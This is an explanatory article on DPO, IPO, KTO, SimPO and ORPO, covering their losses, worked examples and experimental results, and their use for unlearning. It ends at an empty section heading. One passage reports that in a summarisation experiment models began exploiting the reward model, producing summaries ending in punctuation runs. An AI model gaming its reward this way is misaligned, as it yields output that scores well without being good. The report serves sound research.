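# SimPO, ORPO, IPO and KTO, and their use for removing data from language models

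## DPO, its reference model, and what unlearning asks for

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way to fit a model to people's preferences. Throughout training, DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model. Four later methods change DPO's loss. SimPO (simple preference optimization) and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) drop the reference model, while IPO (identity preference optimization) and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) keep it. Researchers have also used losses of this family for machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained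 model.

### How a language model scores an answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking the natural logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + log π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) + …

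Here the policy π is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers. Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so adding a token never raises the total, and long answers tend to score lower than short ones regardless of quality. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens |y| gives the average log-probability, which puts long and short answers on the same scale.

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, the preferred one y_w and the rejected one y_l (for "win" and "lose"). The labels can come from people or from another model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, for instance, sampled five answers to each prompt in some of their experiments, scored them with a ranking model, and kept the best and the worst. Consider a pair with these values, where π_ref is the reference model:

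| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 20 | 10 |
| log π | −12 | −8 |
| log π_ref | −14 | −8.5 |
| Log-ratio (log π minus log π_ref) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Average log-probability under π | −0.6 | −0.8 |

The summed log-probabilities rank the rejected answer (−8) above the preferred one (−12). The policy is about 55 times (e⁴) more likely to produce the rejected answer word for word, mostly because the preferred answer is twice as long. The averages rank the pair correctly, with a geometric mean probability per token of about 0.55 for the preferred answer and 0.45 for the rejected one. The log-ratios, which DPO uses, also rank the preferred answer higher, but they measure how much training has changed each answer's probability.

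### From reward maximisation to the DPO loss

To learn from pairs, one needs an assumption about how preferences arise. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It supposes that each answer has a numerical reward r(x, y) and that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

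P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

RLHF uses this assumption in two stages. Developers fit a separate reward model to the labelled pairs, and then train the policy by reinforcement learning to earn a high reward without straying far from π_ref. For each prompt, the second stage maximises

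E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over answers sampled from the policy. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over those same answers, and the constant β sets the price of moving away. The machinery is heavy. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that the usual version holds in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that estimates future reward.

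Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can solve this problem on paper. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimisation of the average, over the policy's answers, of

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x, y)/β

Now define a new distribution, which multiplies the reference probability of each answer by an exponential of its reward:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The factor Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π_r.

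This is not yet usable, because nobody can sum over every possible answer to compute Z(x). But the formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. (This is also why the derivation needs pairs.) Putting the trainable policy in the place of π_r and taking the negative log-likelihood of the observed preferences gives the DPO loss for one pair:

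L_DPO = −log σ( β [log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] − β [log π(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Each bracket is a log-ratio, and β times the log-ratio is the answer's implicit reward. DPO needs no separate reward model, and training requires no sampling from the policy. For the pair in the table, with β = 0.1 (the paper's default), the implicit rewards are 0.2 and 0.05, so the loss is −log σ(0.15), about 0.621. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. The policy has therefore improved a little on this pair. Some papers scale the loss differently. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) includes an extra factor of 1/β, which would make the loss here 6.21 without changing which policy is best.

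The gradient shows what a training step does:

∇L_DPO = −β · σ(β × log-ratio of y_l − β × log-ratio of y_w) · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

A step down this gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(…) starts at 0.5, has fallen to 0.46 for the example pair, and approaches zero as the preferred answer's implicit reward rises further above the rejected one's. Pairs that the policy already ranks well therefore contribute little to the update. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate, which also happens in unlearning.

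The original tests of DPO covered models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's output beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at its best setting.

### What the reference model does and what it costs

In the reinforcement learning objective, a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. This matters because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted on. The penalty also preserves variety in the answers. DPO keeps this constraint without a separate penalty term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit, because π_ref appears in the loss. Its strength depends on β. With β = 0.1, reducing the loss on the example pair to 0.1 would require the gap between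 the log-ratios to grow from 1.5 to about 22.5, which leaves the policy considerable room to move away from the reference model.

The reference model also constrains training less than the derivation suggests, since the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −3 and −4.5 give the same loss, 0.621, as 2 and 0.5, although in the first case both answers have become less likely than they were at the start. This is a side effect to watch when training a model to give good answers, but the purpose of unlearning is to make a text less likely.

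The reference model also serves as a baseline for each example. In the table, it gives the rejected answer a summed log-probability 5.5 higher than the chosen answer's, and much of that gap reflects length. Under the policy the rejected answer is still ahead, but only by 4, so DPO counts an improvement of 1.5. Subtracting the reference values corrects for whatever made an answer likely or unlikely before training. However, it also means the loss can improve while the model remains more likely to produce the worse answer. Meng and colleagues found that, of the training pairs DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, almost half were ranked wrongly even by average log-probability. This is their main argument for scoring answers by the average alone.

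DPO's reference model modestly increases run time and memory use, because every training pair has to pass through it as well as the policy. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight H100 processors, Meng and colleagues measured about 20% less run time and 10% less peak memory for SimPO than for a plain DPO implementation. They add that DPO can match SimPO's memory use if the programmer runs the reference passes separately, which is possible because the reference model never changes. The memory saving therefore depends partly on how DPO is implemented.

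### Which objectives keep it

The five objectives differ in more than the reference model. The table follows the formulas that Meng and colleagues collected.

| Objective | Reference model | Pairs needed | Length normalisation | Margin | Extra supervised term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | Yes | Yes | No | None | No |
| IPO | Yes | Yes | No | Fixed target for the gap between log-ratios, 1/(2τ) | No |
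| KTO | Yes | No | No | None | No |
| ORPO | No | Yes | Yes | None | Yes, on the preferred answer |
| SimPO | No | Yes | Yes | Target margin γ | No |

*KTO* (2024) is the only one of the four methods that can do without pairs. It needs only a label on each answer, desirable or undesirable. *ORPO* (2024) calls its objective "reference-free" and also "monolithic", meaning that it combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage. "Reference-free" describes only the loss, and SimPO still starts from a fine-tuned model. ORPO can do without one, but Meng and colleagues started it from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the other methods to keep their comparison fair, and it did better from there than from a base model. They also acknowledge that without an explicit tie to the starting model, a policy could, in principle, reach a low loss and still degenerate, though they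 did not see this happen with proper tuning.

In the table, dropping the reference model and normalising for length go together, but either can be done without the other. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes a length-normalised DPO that keeps the reference model. CPO, which Meng and colleagues also tested, drops the reference model and uses summed log-probabilities without normalising for length. A difference in results between DPO and SimPO therefore does not by itself show that the reference model was the cause.

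### What unlearning means

In unlearning, someone wants a model to stop depending on part of its training data, perhaps because a person has invoked a legal right to erasure or because a publisher disputes the licence. Unlike DPO's training data, such a request does not include ranked pairs of answers. The data to remove are called the forget set, and the rest of the training data are the retain set. The standard of success is the retrained model, which is the model that the same training procedure would have produced from the retain set alone.

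Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different models. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) therefore defines the standard using probability distributions. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces follow the same distribution as models produced by retraining. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions, measured on the models' parameters or their behaviour, stays within a chosen tolerance. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough for exactness.

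Retraining a large model for every request is too expensive, so most methods fine-tune the existing model on a combined loss:

J = λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r

L_r is usually the ordinary training loss on retained data, which protects the model's other abilities. L_f is meant to remove the forget set, and the weights λ_f and λ_r set the balance between the two losses. Xu and colleagues allow for a third term that penalises distance from the original parameters. The methods differ mainly in L_f. The simplest choice, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the training loss on the forget set, but used alone it soon ruins the model.

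An alternative is to use a preference loss. One can apply DPO directly, with the forget-set answer as the rejected one and a reply such as "I don't know" as the preferred one, or leave out the preferred answer, as negative preference optimization (NPO) does. Preference training keeps the model near the reference model because the reference is a sound starting point, but in unlearning the reference still contains the forget set, so a pull towards it on that data works against the task. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) has since brought ideas from unlearning into ordinary preference training, using NPO and its reference-free version, SimNPO, as templates for a penalty.

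None of these removal losses includes the retrained model, so they lower a text's probability without any information about how far retraining would have lowered it. Suppose the text to forget is the rejected answer from the earlier example, with a log-probability of −8.5 in the original model and −15 in a retrained model. An unlearned model that assigns it −60 gets a better score than one that assigns it −15 on any test that only checks whether the text still comes out, even though only the second model agrees with retraining on this text.

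Some researchers do define the task by that kind of test. *LACUNA* (2026) follows a 2024 definition under which the output on a forget prompt should move as far as possible from the unwanted answer, so −60 is better than −15. Yoon and colleagues object that a retrained model may well give partly correct answers from what it learned elsewhere, so the lowest score is not the closest match to that model. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for the retraining standard and class gradient ascent and NPO as "output likelihood suppression".

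Suppressing an output and removing data are separate goals, and a model can meet either one without the other. Xu and colleagues define behavioural suppression as blocking an output while the influence of the data remains potentially recoverable, and they note that a refusal does not establish removal. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model retrained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman, which might still draw something that resembles him because such models generalise beyond their training examples. Retraining therefore satisfies a request to remove data but not a request to prevent an output.

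*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places an intermediate level between the two, where the model's internal representations of the material are weakened but not lost, and puts most gradient-based methods at the level of suppression. Testing a particular method against the retraining standard requires a retrained model, which is seldom available for a large commercial system. The benchmark TOFU avoids this problem by using biographies of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune one model on all 200 and another without the authors to be forgotten, and the second serves as the retrained model. TOFU's forget quality score measures how closely an unlearned model resembles the retrained one on the forget set, and its model utility score measures performance on everything else.

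## IPO and its fixed target for the preference gap

IPO replaces DPO's log-sigmoid loss with a squared loss. Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024). They had found that DPO's regularization toward the reference model can fail completely when the preference data are one-sided.

### One objective behind RLHF, DPO and IPO

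DPO's derivation converts preferences into rewards through the Bradley-Terry model. Azar and colleagues work with the preference probabilities themselves. Let p(y beats y′) be the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers answer y to answer y′, and let μ be the distribution that supplied the answers for comparison. For each prompt, their objective is to maximise

E[Ψ(p(y beats y′))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

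where y comes from the policy and y′ from μ. Ψ can be any function that never decreases, and τ does the job that β does in RLHF. The algebra that solved the RLHF problem also solves this one. The best policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ), where g(y) is the average of Ψ(p(y beats y′)) over y′

so g takes the place of the reward.

RLHF and DPO correspond to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that y beats y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, and the constant does not affect the best policy. IPO corresponds to the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, which makes g(y) the average probability that y beats an answer drawn from μ.

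The log-odds and identity functions treat near-certain preferences very differently. Raising a win probability from 50% to 73% adds one point on the log-odds scale, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. On the identity scale, the same increases add 0.23 and 0.006. The scales differ this much because log-odds grow without limit as the probability approaches one.

IPO scores an answer by its win rate, so the score depends on which answers it is compared with, and is higher when they are weak. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to study this dependence because IPO's solution can be written as an explicit function of the preferences, the sampling distribution and the reference model.

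### When one answer always wins

Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. If 80% of raters prefer A, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is log 4, or about 1.39. Under DPO's optimal policy, the gap between the two log-ratios is this reward gap divided by β. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, as intended. At β = 10, the gap between the log-ratios is 0.14, and A's probability rises only to about 53%.

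If every rater prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry model requires σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1, which no finite reward gap can satisfy. An infinite gap divided by β is still infinite, so the best policy never produces B, however large β is.

Under IPO, A wins half the time against itself and always against B, so its average win rate is 0.75 and B's is 0.25. The gap between the log-ratios is therefore 0.5/τ, and A's probability is σ(0.5/τ). This probability is 99.3% at τ = 0.1, 62% at τ = 1 and 51% at τ = 10, so τ still controls how far the policy moves. The table gives the best gap for different levels of agreement among raters.

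| Raters who prefer A | Best gap under DPO, β = 0.1 | Best gap under IPO, τ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | Infinite | 5 |

A pair with a single label is always unanimous. Even with three raters per pair and a true preference of 80% for A, all three will choose A about half the time, and the observed preference will then be 100%. Azar and colleagues expect this to matter most for language models, where the number of possible answers is enormous and few of them are compared more than once.

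"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" also explains why ordinary RLHF overfits unanimous preferences less than DPO does. In principle, RLHF's separate reward model should also assign infinite rewards to unanimous data. In practice, developers regularise the reward model and it underfits, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection, though stopping training early can still limit the overfitting.

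### A squared loss with a finite target

Because g is unknown, training on pairs requires a loss that does not depend on it. The formula for the best policy implies that h, the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers, should equal (g(y_w) − g(y_l))/τ, and a squared error would enforce this. Azar and colleagues prove that the difference in g can be replaced with the recorded label, one for a win and zero for a loss, without changing the best policy. The replacement is valid on average across pairs sampled from μ, not for each pair separately.

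Every labelled pair then supplies two terms. Read as a win for y_w, it has a target of 1/τ; read as a loss for y_l, it has a target of zero. Averaging them gives

½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + a constant

which is where the factor of two in the target comes from. Written out, the loss for one pair is

L_IPO = ( [log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] − [log π(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1/(2τ) )²

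The original paper multiplies this by τ, which changes the size of the loss but not its minimum. In the example pair from the previous section, the log-ratios are 2 and 0.5, so the gap is 1.5. With τ = 0.1, the target is 5 and the loss is (1.5 − 5)² = 12.25. The next table shows both losses as the gap grows. The slope is the change in the loss per unit of gap, and a negative slope means training widens the gap.

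| Gap | IPO loss, τ = 0.1 | IPO slope | DPO loss, β = 0.1 | DPO slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25 | −10 | 0.693 | −0.050 |
| 1.5 | 12.25 | −7 | 0.621 | −0.046 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.474 | −0.038 |
| 8.5 | 12.25 | +7 | 0.356 | −0.030 |
| 50 | 2,025 | +90 | 0.007 | −0.001 |

The sizes of the two slopes are not comparable, since either loss can be rescaled, but their signs are comparable. DPO's slope shrinks toward zero but stays negative, so training keeps widening the gap even for pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. IPO's slope is zero at the target and positive beyond it, so training narrows a gap that has overshot. In *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues put DPO and IPO in a single family of losses that differ only in the convex function they apply to the gap, and they attribute each method's regularisation to the shape of that function.

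IPO restrains only the gap, so both answers can still become less likely together, as under DPO.

### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested the theory on bandit problems, in which a policy chooses among a few actions with no prompt or text. The policy was a softmax over one adjustable number per action. They trained it for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser and repeated each run with ten random seeds, which gave nearly identical results.

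The simplest test had three actions and three recorded preferences: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. DPO's policy converged on always choosing a at every value of τ tested, while IPO's policy remained mixed when τ was large. Minimising the IPO loss by hand confirms this for IPO. With a uniform reference, the probabilities of a, b and c are 45%, 32% and 23% at τ = 1, and about 96%, 3% and 0.1% at τ = 0.1. The target is not always reachable, because the gap between a and c must equal the sum of the other two gaps, so all three cannot be 1/(2τ) at once. In the solution, the gap between a and c is a third larger than the target.

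The other two tests are harder to interpret. In one, the paper reports that DPO drove the probability of an action missing from the data to zero regardless of τ, while IPO's result varied with τ. But the printed dataset contains only two comparisons, both between the other two actions, with one win each. With those data, neither loss depends on the missing action's parameter, so training would not change it. The paper's appendix analyses a similar case, in which a third action never appears in a comparison, and finds infinitely many policies that minimise the IPO loss. The claim does hold for an action that has lost at least once and never won, as many answers in a real dataset have, because lowering that action's probability always reduces the DPO loss.

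The last test used four actions with partly circular preferences. Action 4 beat each of the others 75% of the time, while action 1 beat action 2 99% of the time and lost to the other two. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured action 4 and DPO favoured action 1. The paper's explanation is that DPO gives excessive weight to the 99%, but DPO's result does not follow from the printed win rates alone. If every pair is compared equally often, minimising DPO's loss ranks actions by their average win rate, and action 4's is higher (0.69 against 0.50). The result may therefore depend on how the comparisons were sampled.

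The case for IPO rests mainly on the two-answer algebra and the first bandit test, both of which are sound. The algebra describes a fully trained policy that can set every probability freely, and the paper has no experiments on language models. The uniqueness proof also assumes that μ covers every answer the reference model might give, and no preference dataset comes close to that coverage.

### Averaging over tokens, and what happens to τ

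The published IPO loss uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the version in TRL, Hugging Face's widely used library for preference training, came to use the average per token. The 2024 edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page, for version 0.9.4, states that the IPO loss averages the log-likelihoods "as per the paper", whereas DPO's sums them. In fact, the paper never discussed the question, as Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), including Azar, point out in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*. A 2026 edition of the Hugging Face page no longer mentions averaging in its entry for IPO, although the *TRL documentation* for a related method, TPO, still specifies length-normalised log-probabilities for the same loss. Comparing published IPO results therefore requires knowing which version produced them.

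Averaging the log-ratios over tokens makes the target a per-token gap, so a value of τ that requires a modest change under the published loss requires an extreme one under the averaged loss. In the example pair, the preferred answer's log-ratio of 2 is spread over 20 tokens and the rejected answer's 0.5 over 10, so the averages are 0.1 and 0.05 and the gap is 0.05. With τ unchanged at 0.1, the target is still 5, but now per token. The preferred answer's average log-probability under the reference model is −0.7, and log-probabilities cannot exceed zero, so it can rise by at most 0.7 per token. The rejected answer would have to fall by at least 4.3 per token, taking its total log-probability from −8.5 under the reference model to −51.5 or lower.

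Grinsztajn and colleagues give averaging a theoretical basis. They convert the reference model into one that scores each answer by its geometric mean probability per token, solve the usual reward problem with the converted model as the reference, and then reverse the conversion. This gives the original loss with each log-ratio divided by the length of its answer. τ then limits movement per token, so the total movement it permits grows with the length of the answer.

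They tested both versions of IPO and DPO by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to summarise Reddit posts, with a trained reward model as the judge. IPO's best constant was 0.01 with summed log-probabilities and 0.3 with averages. (The main text describes this as a tenfold increase, but the values in the appendix make it thirtyfold.) These constants correspond to targets of 50 for the total gap and about 1.7 for the gap per token. The two targets agree for a 30-token answer, which is about the length of a short summary.

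IPO stops widening the gap at a fixed target, but at the best setting, a target of 50, DPO has almost stopped widening it by that point too. DPO did best in the same experiment with β = 0.1, and at that setting the slope of its loss falls to about 1% of its starting value by the time the gap reaches 50.

Averaging had mixed results. During the first one and a half passes through the data, the averaged versions earned higher rewards for summaries of a given length. Later in training, all the methods began to exploit the reward model, and the averaged ones did so more, with some summaries ending in long runs of punctuation. IPO's finite target did not prevent this. The reward model used for scoring agreed with the human ranking on only about 72% of held-out pairs, so the gains are also provisional.

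### IPO's target and SimPO's margin

SimPO's loss also contains a constant that sets how far the preferred answer should lead, the target margin γ, and Meng and colleagues describe IPO as having a similar margin. The resemblance is clearest when both losses are written in terms of d, the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards. For IPO, d is τ times the gap between the log-ratios. For SimPO, it is β times the difference between the average log-probabilities. Up to a constant factor, the losses are

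IPO: (d − ½)²  SimPO: −log σ(d − γ)

IPO's ½ is a target, whereas SimPO's γ is an offset that shifts the log-sigmoid curve to the right. When d equals γ, SimPO's loss is log 2, about 0.693, and the push to increase d is still at half its maximum strength. When d exceeds γ by 3, the loss is about 0.05 and there is still a weak push to increase d. Raising γ therefore strengthens the push on pairs that would otherwise receive little, but no value of γ makes the push stop or reverse.

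The two constants also have different starting points. IPO measures how much the preference gap has changed from the reference model's, so the gap must still grow by the full 1/(2τ) even for a pair that the reference model already ranked correctly by a wide margin. SimPO has no reference model, so a gap that existed before training counts towards γ. In Meng and colleagues' chat benchmarks, IPO mostly scored below both SimPO and DPO, but the methods differ in too many ways for those scores to isolate the effect of a fixed target.

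## KTO and learning from single labelled answers

DPO and IPO both learn from two answers to the same prompt. Everyday feedback rarely comes in pairs, since a user who gives a reply a thumbs-down has usually seen only that reply. KTO learns from single answers, each labelled desirable or undesirable. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford University and Contextual AI proposed it in *KTO*. They modelled its loss on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes.

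KTO grew out of an experiment in which Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models with a simplified form of PPO. It never sampled new answers, and it gave every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected answer −1. Surprisingly, it did as well as DPO on six of seven models and did worse only on the largest, the 30-billion-parameter Llama. This suggested that labelling each answer good or bad might be enough for training, given a suitable loss.

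### What KTO takes from prospect theory

In prospect theory, people judge an outcome z by how far it lies above or below a reference point z₀. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula for its subjective value is

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for gains, and v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α for losses

In their experiments with monetary gambles, the median values were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. Because α is below one, people are less sensitive to changes further from the reference point. A gain of $200 is worth only about 1.84 times as much as a gain of $100. The factor λ measures loss aversion, so losing $100 weighs 2.25 times as heavily as winning $100.

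KTO's value function takes the log-ratio as its input instead of an amount of money. The power function made training numerically unstable, so KTO replaces it with a sigmoid, which also flattens in both directions. Instead of λ, KTO uses two constants, λ_D for desirable answers and λ_U for undesirable ones.

KTO keeps less of loss aversion than of the other two ideas it borrows from prospect theory. Both constants are 1 by default, and an answer's label determines which one applies, regardless of which side of the reference point the answer falls on. When one label is more common than the other, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the constants so that desirable answers carry between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. They suggest reversing this for tasks such as preventing toxic output. They also concede that people almost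 certainly do not value text the way they value money. Prospect theory therefore explains where the loss function came from, but evidence for using it has to come from experiments.

### The loss for a single answer

For a desirable answer, the loss is

L = λ_D (1 − σ(β(log-ratio − z₀)))

and for an undesirable one it is

L = λ_U (1 − σ(β(z₀ − log-ratio)))

Training therefore raises the log-ratio of a desirable answer and lowers that of an undesirable one. An answer whose log-ratio equals z₀ has a loss of half its λ.

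KTO treats the example pair from the first section as two separate examples, which need not appear in the same batch. With β = 0.1, z₀ = 1 and both λ = 1, the preferred answer's log-ratio of 2 gives a loss of 1 − σ(0.1), about 0.475. The rejected answer's log-ratio of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 − σ(0.05), about 0.488. Both answers are only just on the correct side of z₀.

DPO's loss would be the same with log-ratios of −3 for the desirable answer and −4.5 for the undesirable one. KTO's losses would be 0.599 and 0.366, and the first is higher than before because the desirable answer has become less likely. But the sum of the two losses only rises from 0.963 to 0.965, because the sigmoid is almost straight near z₀. With equal numbers of good and bad answers and small log-ratios, KTO therefore gives only slight protection against both becoming less likely together. Ethayarajh and colleagues report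 that both can fall when the learning rate is too high.

### Estimating the reference point

KTO sets its reference point, z₀, to the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio over the policy's own answers. A desirable answer therefore has to gain more probability than a typical answer has gained. DPO fits the same scheme, but its reference point is the rejected answer from the same pair.

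Computing z₀ exactly would mean sampling new answers throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead estimates it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the answer to the next prompt, and the last prompt with the first answer. It averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 3, 1, −1 and 1, then z₀ is 1 for the whole batch. KTO doesn't use the prompts' own answers for this estimate because they are in the dataset for being unusually good or bad, so their log-ratios tend to be extreme.

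The estimate of z₀ is biased and requires an extra pass through the models. Ethayarajh and colleagues say one can skip it and set z₀ to zero if the reference model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the desirable answers, because the estimate then soon approaches zero.

KTO treats z₀ as a constant during each update and passes no gradient through it. The stated reason is stability. If gradients did pass through z₀, training could also reduce the loss by lowering z₀ for desirable answers and raising it for undesirable ones. This would change the probabilities of the mismatched answers, which nobody has labelled as replies to those prompts. Because z₀ is constant, it affects only the size of each update and does not work as a KL penalty, so no update directly pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

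### Answers far from the reference point

The gradient for one answer is

∇L = ∓ λβ · σ(βd)(1 − σ(βd)) · ∇log π(y|x), where d = log-ratio − z₀

with a minus sign for a desirable answer and a plus sign for an undesirable one. The product σ(βd)(1 − σ(βd)) peaks at 0.25 when d is zero and shrinks on both sides. The table shows the slope for a desirable answer, beside DPO's slope when the gap between its two log-ratios has the same value.

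| d, or DPO's gap | KTO loss, desirable answer | KTO slope, β = 0.1 | DPO slope, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −50 | 0.993 | −0.0007 | −0.0993 |
| −20 | 0.881 | −0.0105 | −0.0881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.0250 | −0.0500 |
| 20 | 0.119 | −0.0105 | −0.0119 |
| 50 | 0.007 | −0.0007 | −0.0007 |

The two methods differ on the examples that the policy gets badly wrong, where DPO pushes hardest and KTO hardly pushes at all.

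This helps when the label is wrong. If someone has labelled a poor answer desirable by mistake, training on the other data makes such answers less likely, so its log-ratio drops far below z₀ and the label loses its influence. But a correct label on an answer that is hard to learn can lose its influence in the same way, and the model then underfits. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a lower β and more passes through the data to reduce this risk. At β = 0.01, the slope at d = −50 is still 94% of its peak, though the peak is ten times lower than at β = 0.1.

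### The original experiments

The main comparison covered four Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three Llama models (7, 13 and 30 billion), trained on a mixture of the public preference datasets Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP. KTO received the same data as DPO, with each pair split into two examples. GPT-4 judged the models' output against the dataset answers that would have been the targets for supervised fine-tuning.

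After supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DPO performed similarly at all model sizes. Without it, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. At 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO without fine-tuning was competitive with KTO after fine-tuning, which was not true of any other method tested. DPO without fine-tuning produced much longer, rambling answers that included whole made-up conversations.

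Another set of runs trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, for one pass through the UltraFeedback dataset. GSM8K tests school mathematics, BBH tests difficult reasoning, and TydiQA tests question answering in several languages. AlpacaEval 2 measures a win rate, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
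| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, z₀ fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with −log σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO without a reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 9.7 |

KTO beats DPO by a wide margin on every benchmark here except TydiQA, where it lost five points. Splitting each pair into two examples can give KTO twice as many updates as DPO at the same batch size. *Humanline* (2025) doubles KTO's batch size to avoid this. The run with one answer per prompt, which used half the data, suggests that the extra updates explain only a small part of the difference.

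The −log σ version is the most direct test of whether letting the gradient fade on hard examples helps. It gives KTO the same loss curve as DPO, so the gradient stays large for answers far on the wrong side of z₀, and most of KTO's advantage over DPO disappears. This result comes from one model and one dataset, and other researchers have chosen the opposite design. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) also learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, but trains the implicit reward as a classifier with a cross-entropy loss, which has the −log σ shape. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) prefers that method to KTO's because it keeps gradients informative across examples.

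To test whether KTO depended on pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers for the 7-billion-parameter Llama and kept all the undesirable ones. They raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate, and the model still outperformed DPO trained on the full data. With Mistral-7B and OpenAssistant, they kept one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the dataset's 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. With margins of error near 3.7 points, these differences are not conclusive. The difference between full KTO and DPO was clearer with human judges, who gave them win rates of 72.9% and 62.1% over 214 comparisons each.

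Learning from unpaired bad answers also suits unlearning. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) uses a modified KTO loss as an unlearning baseline.

### When paired data favour DPO

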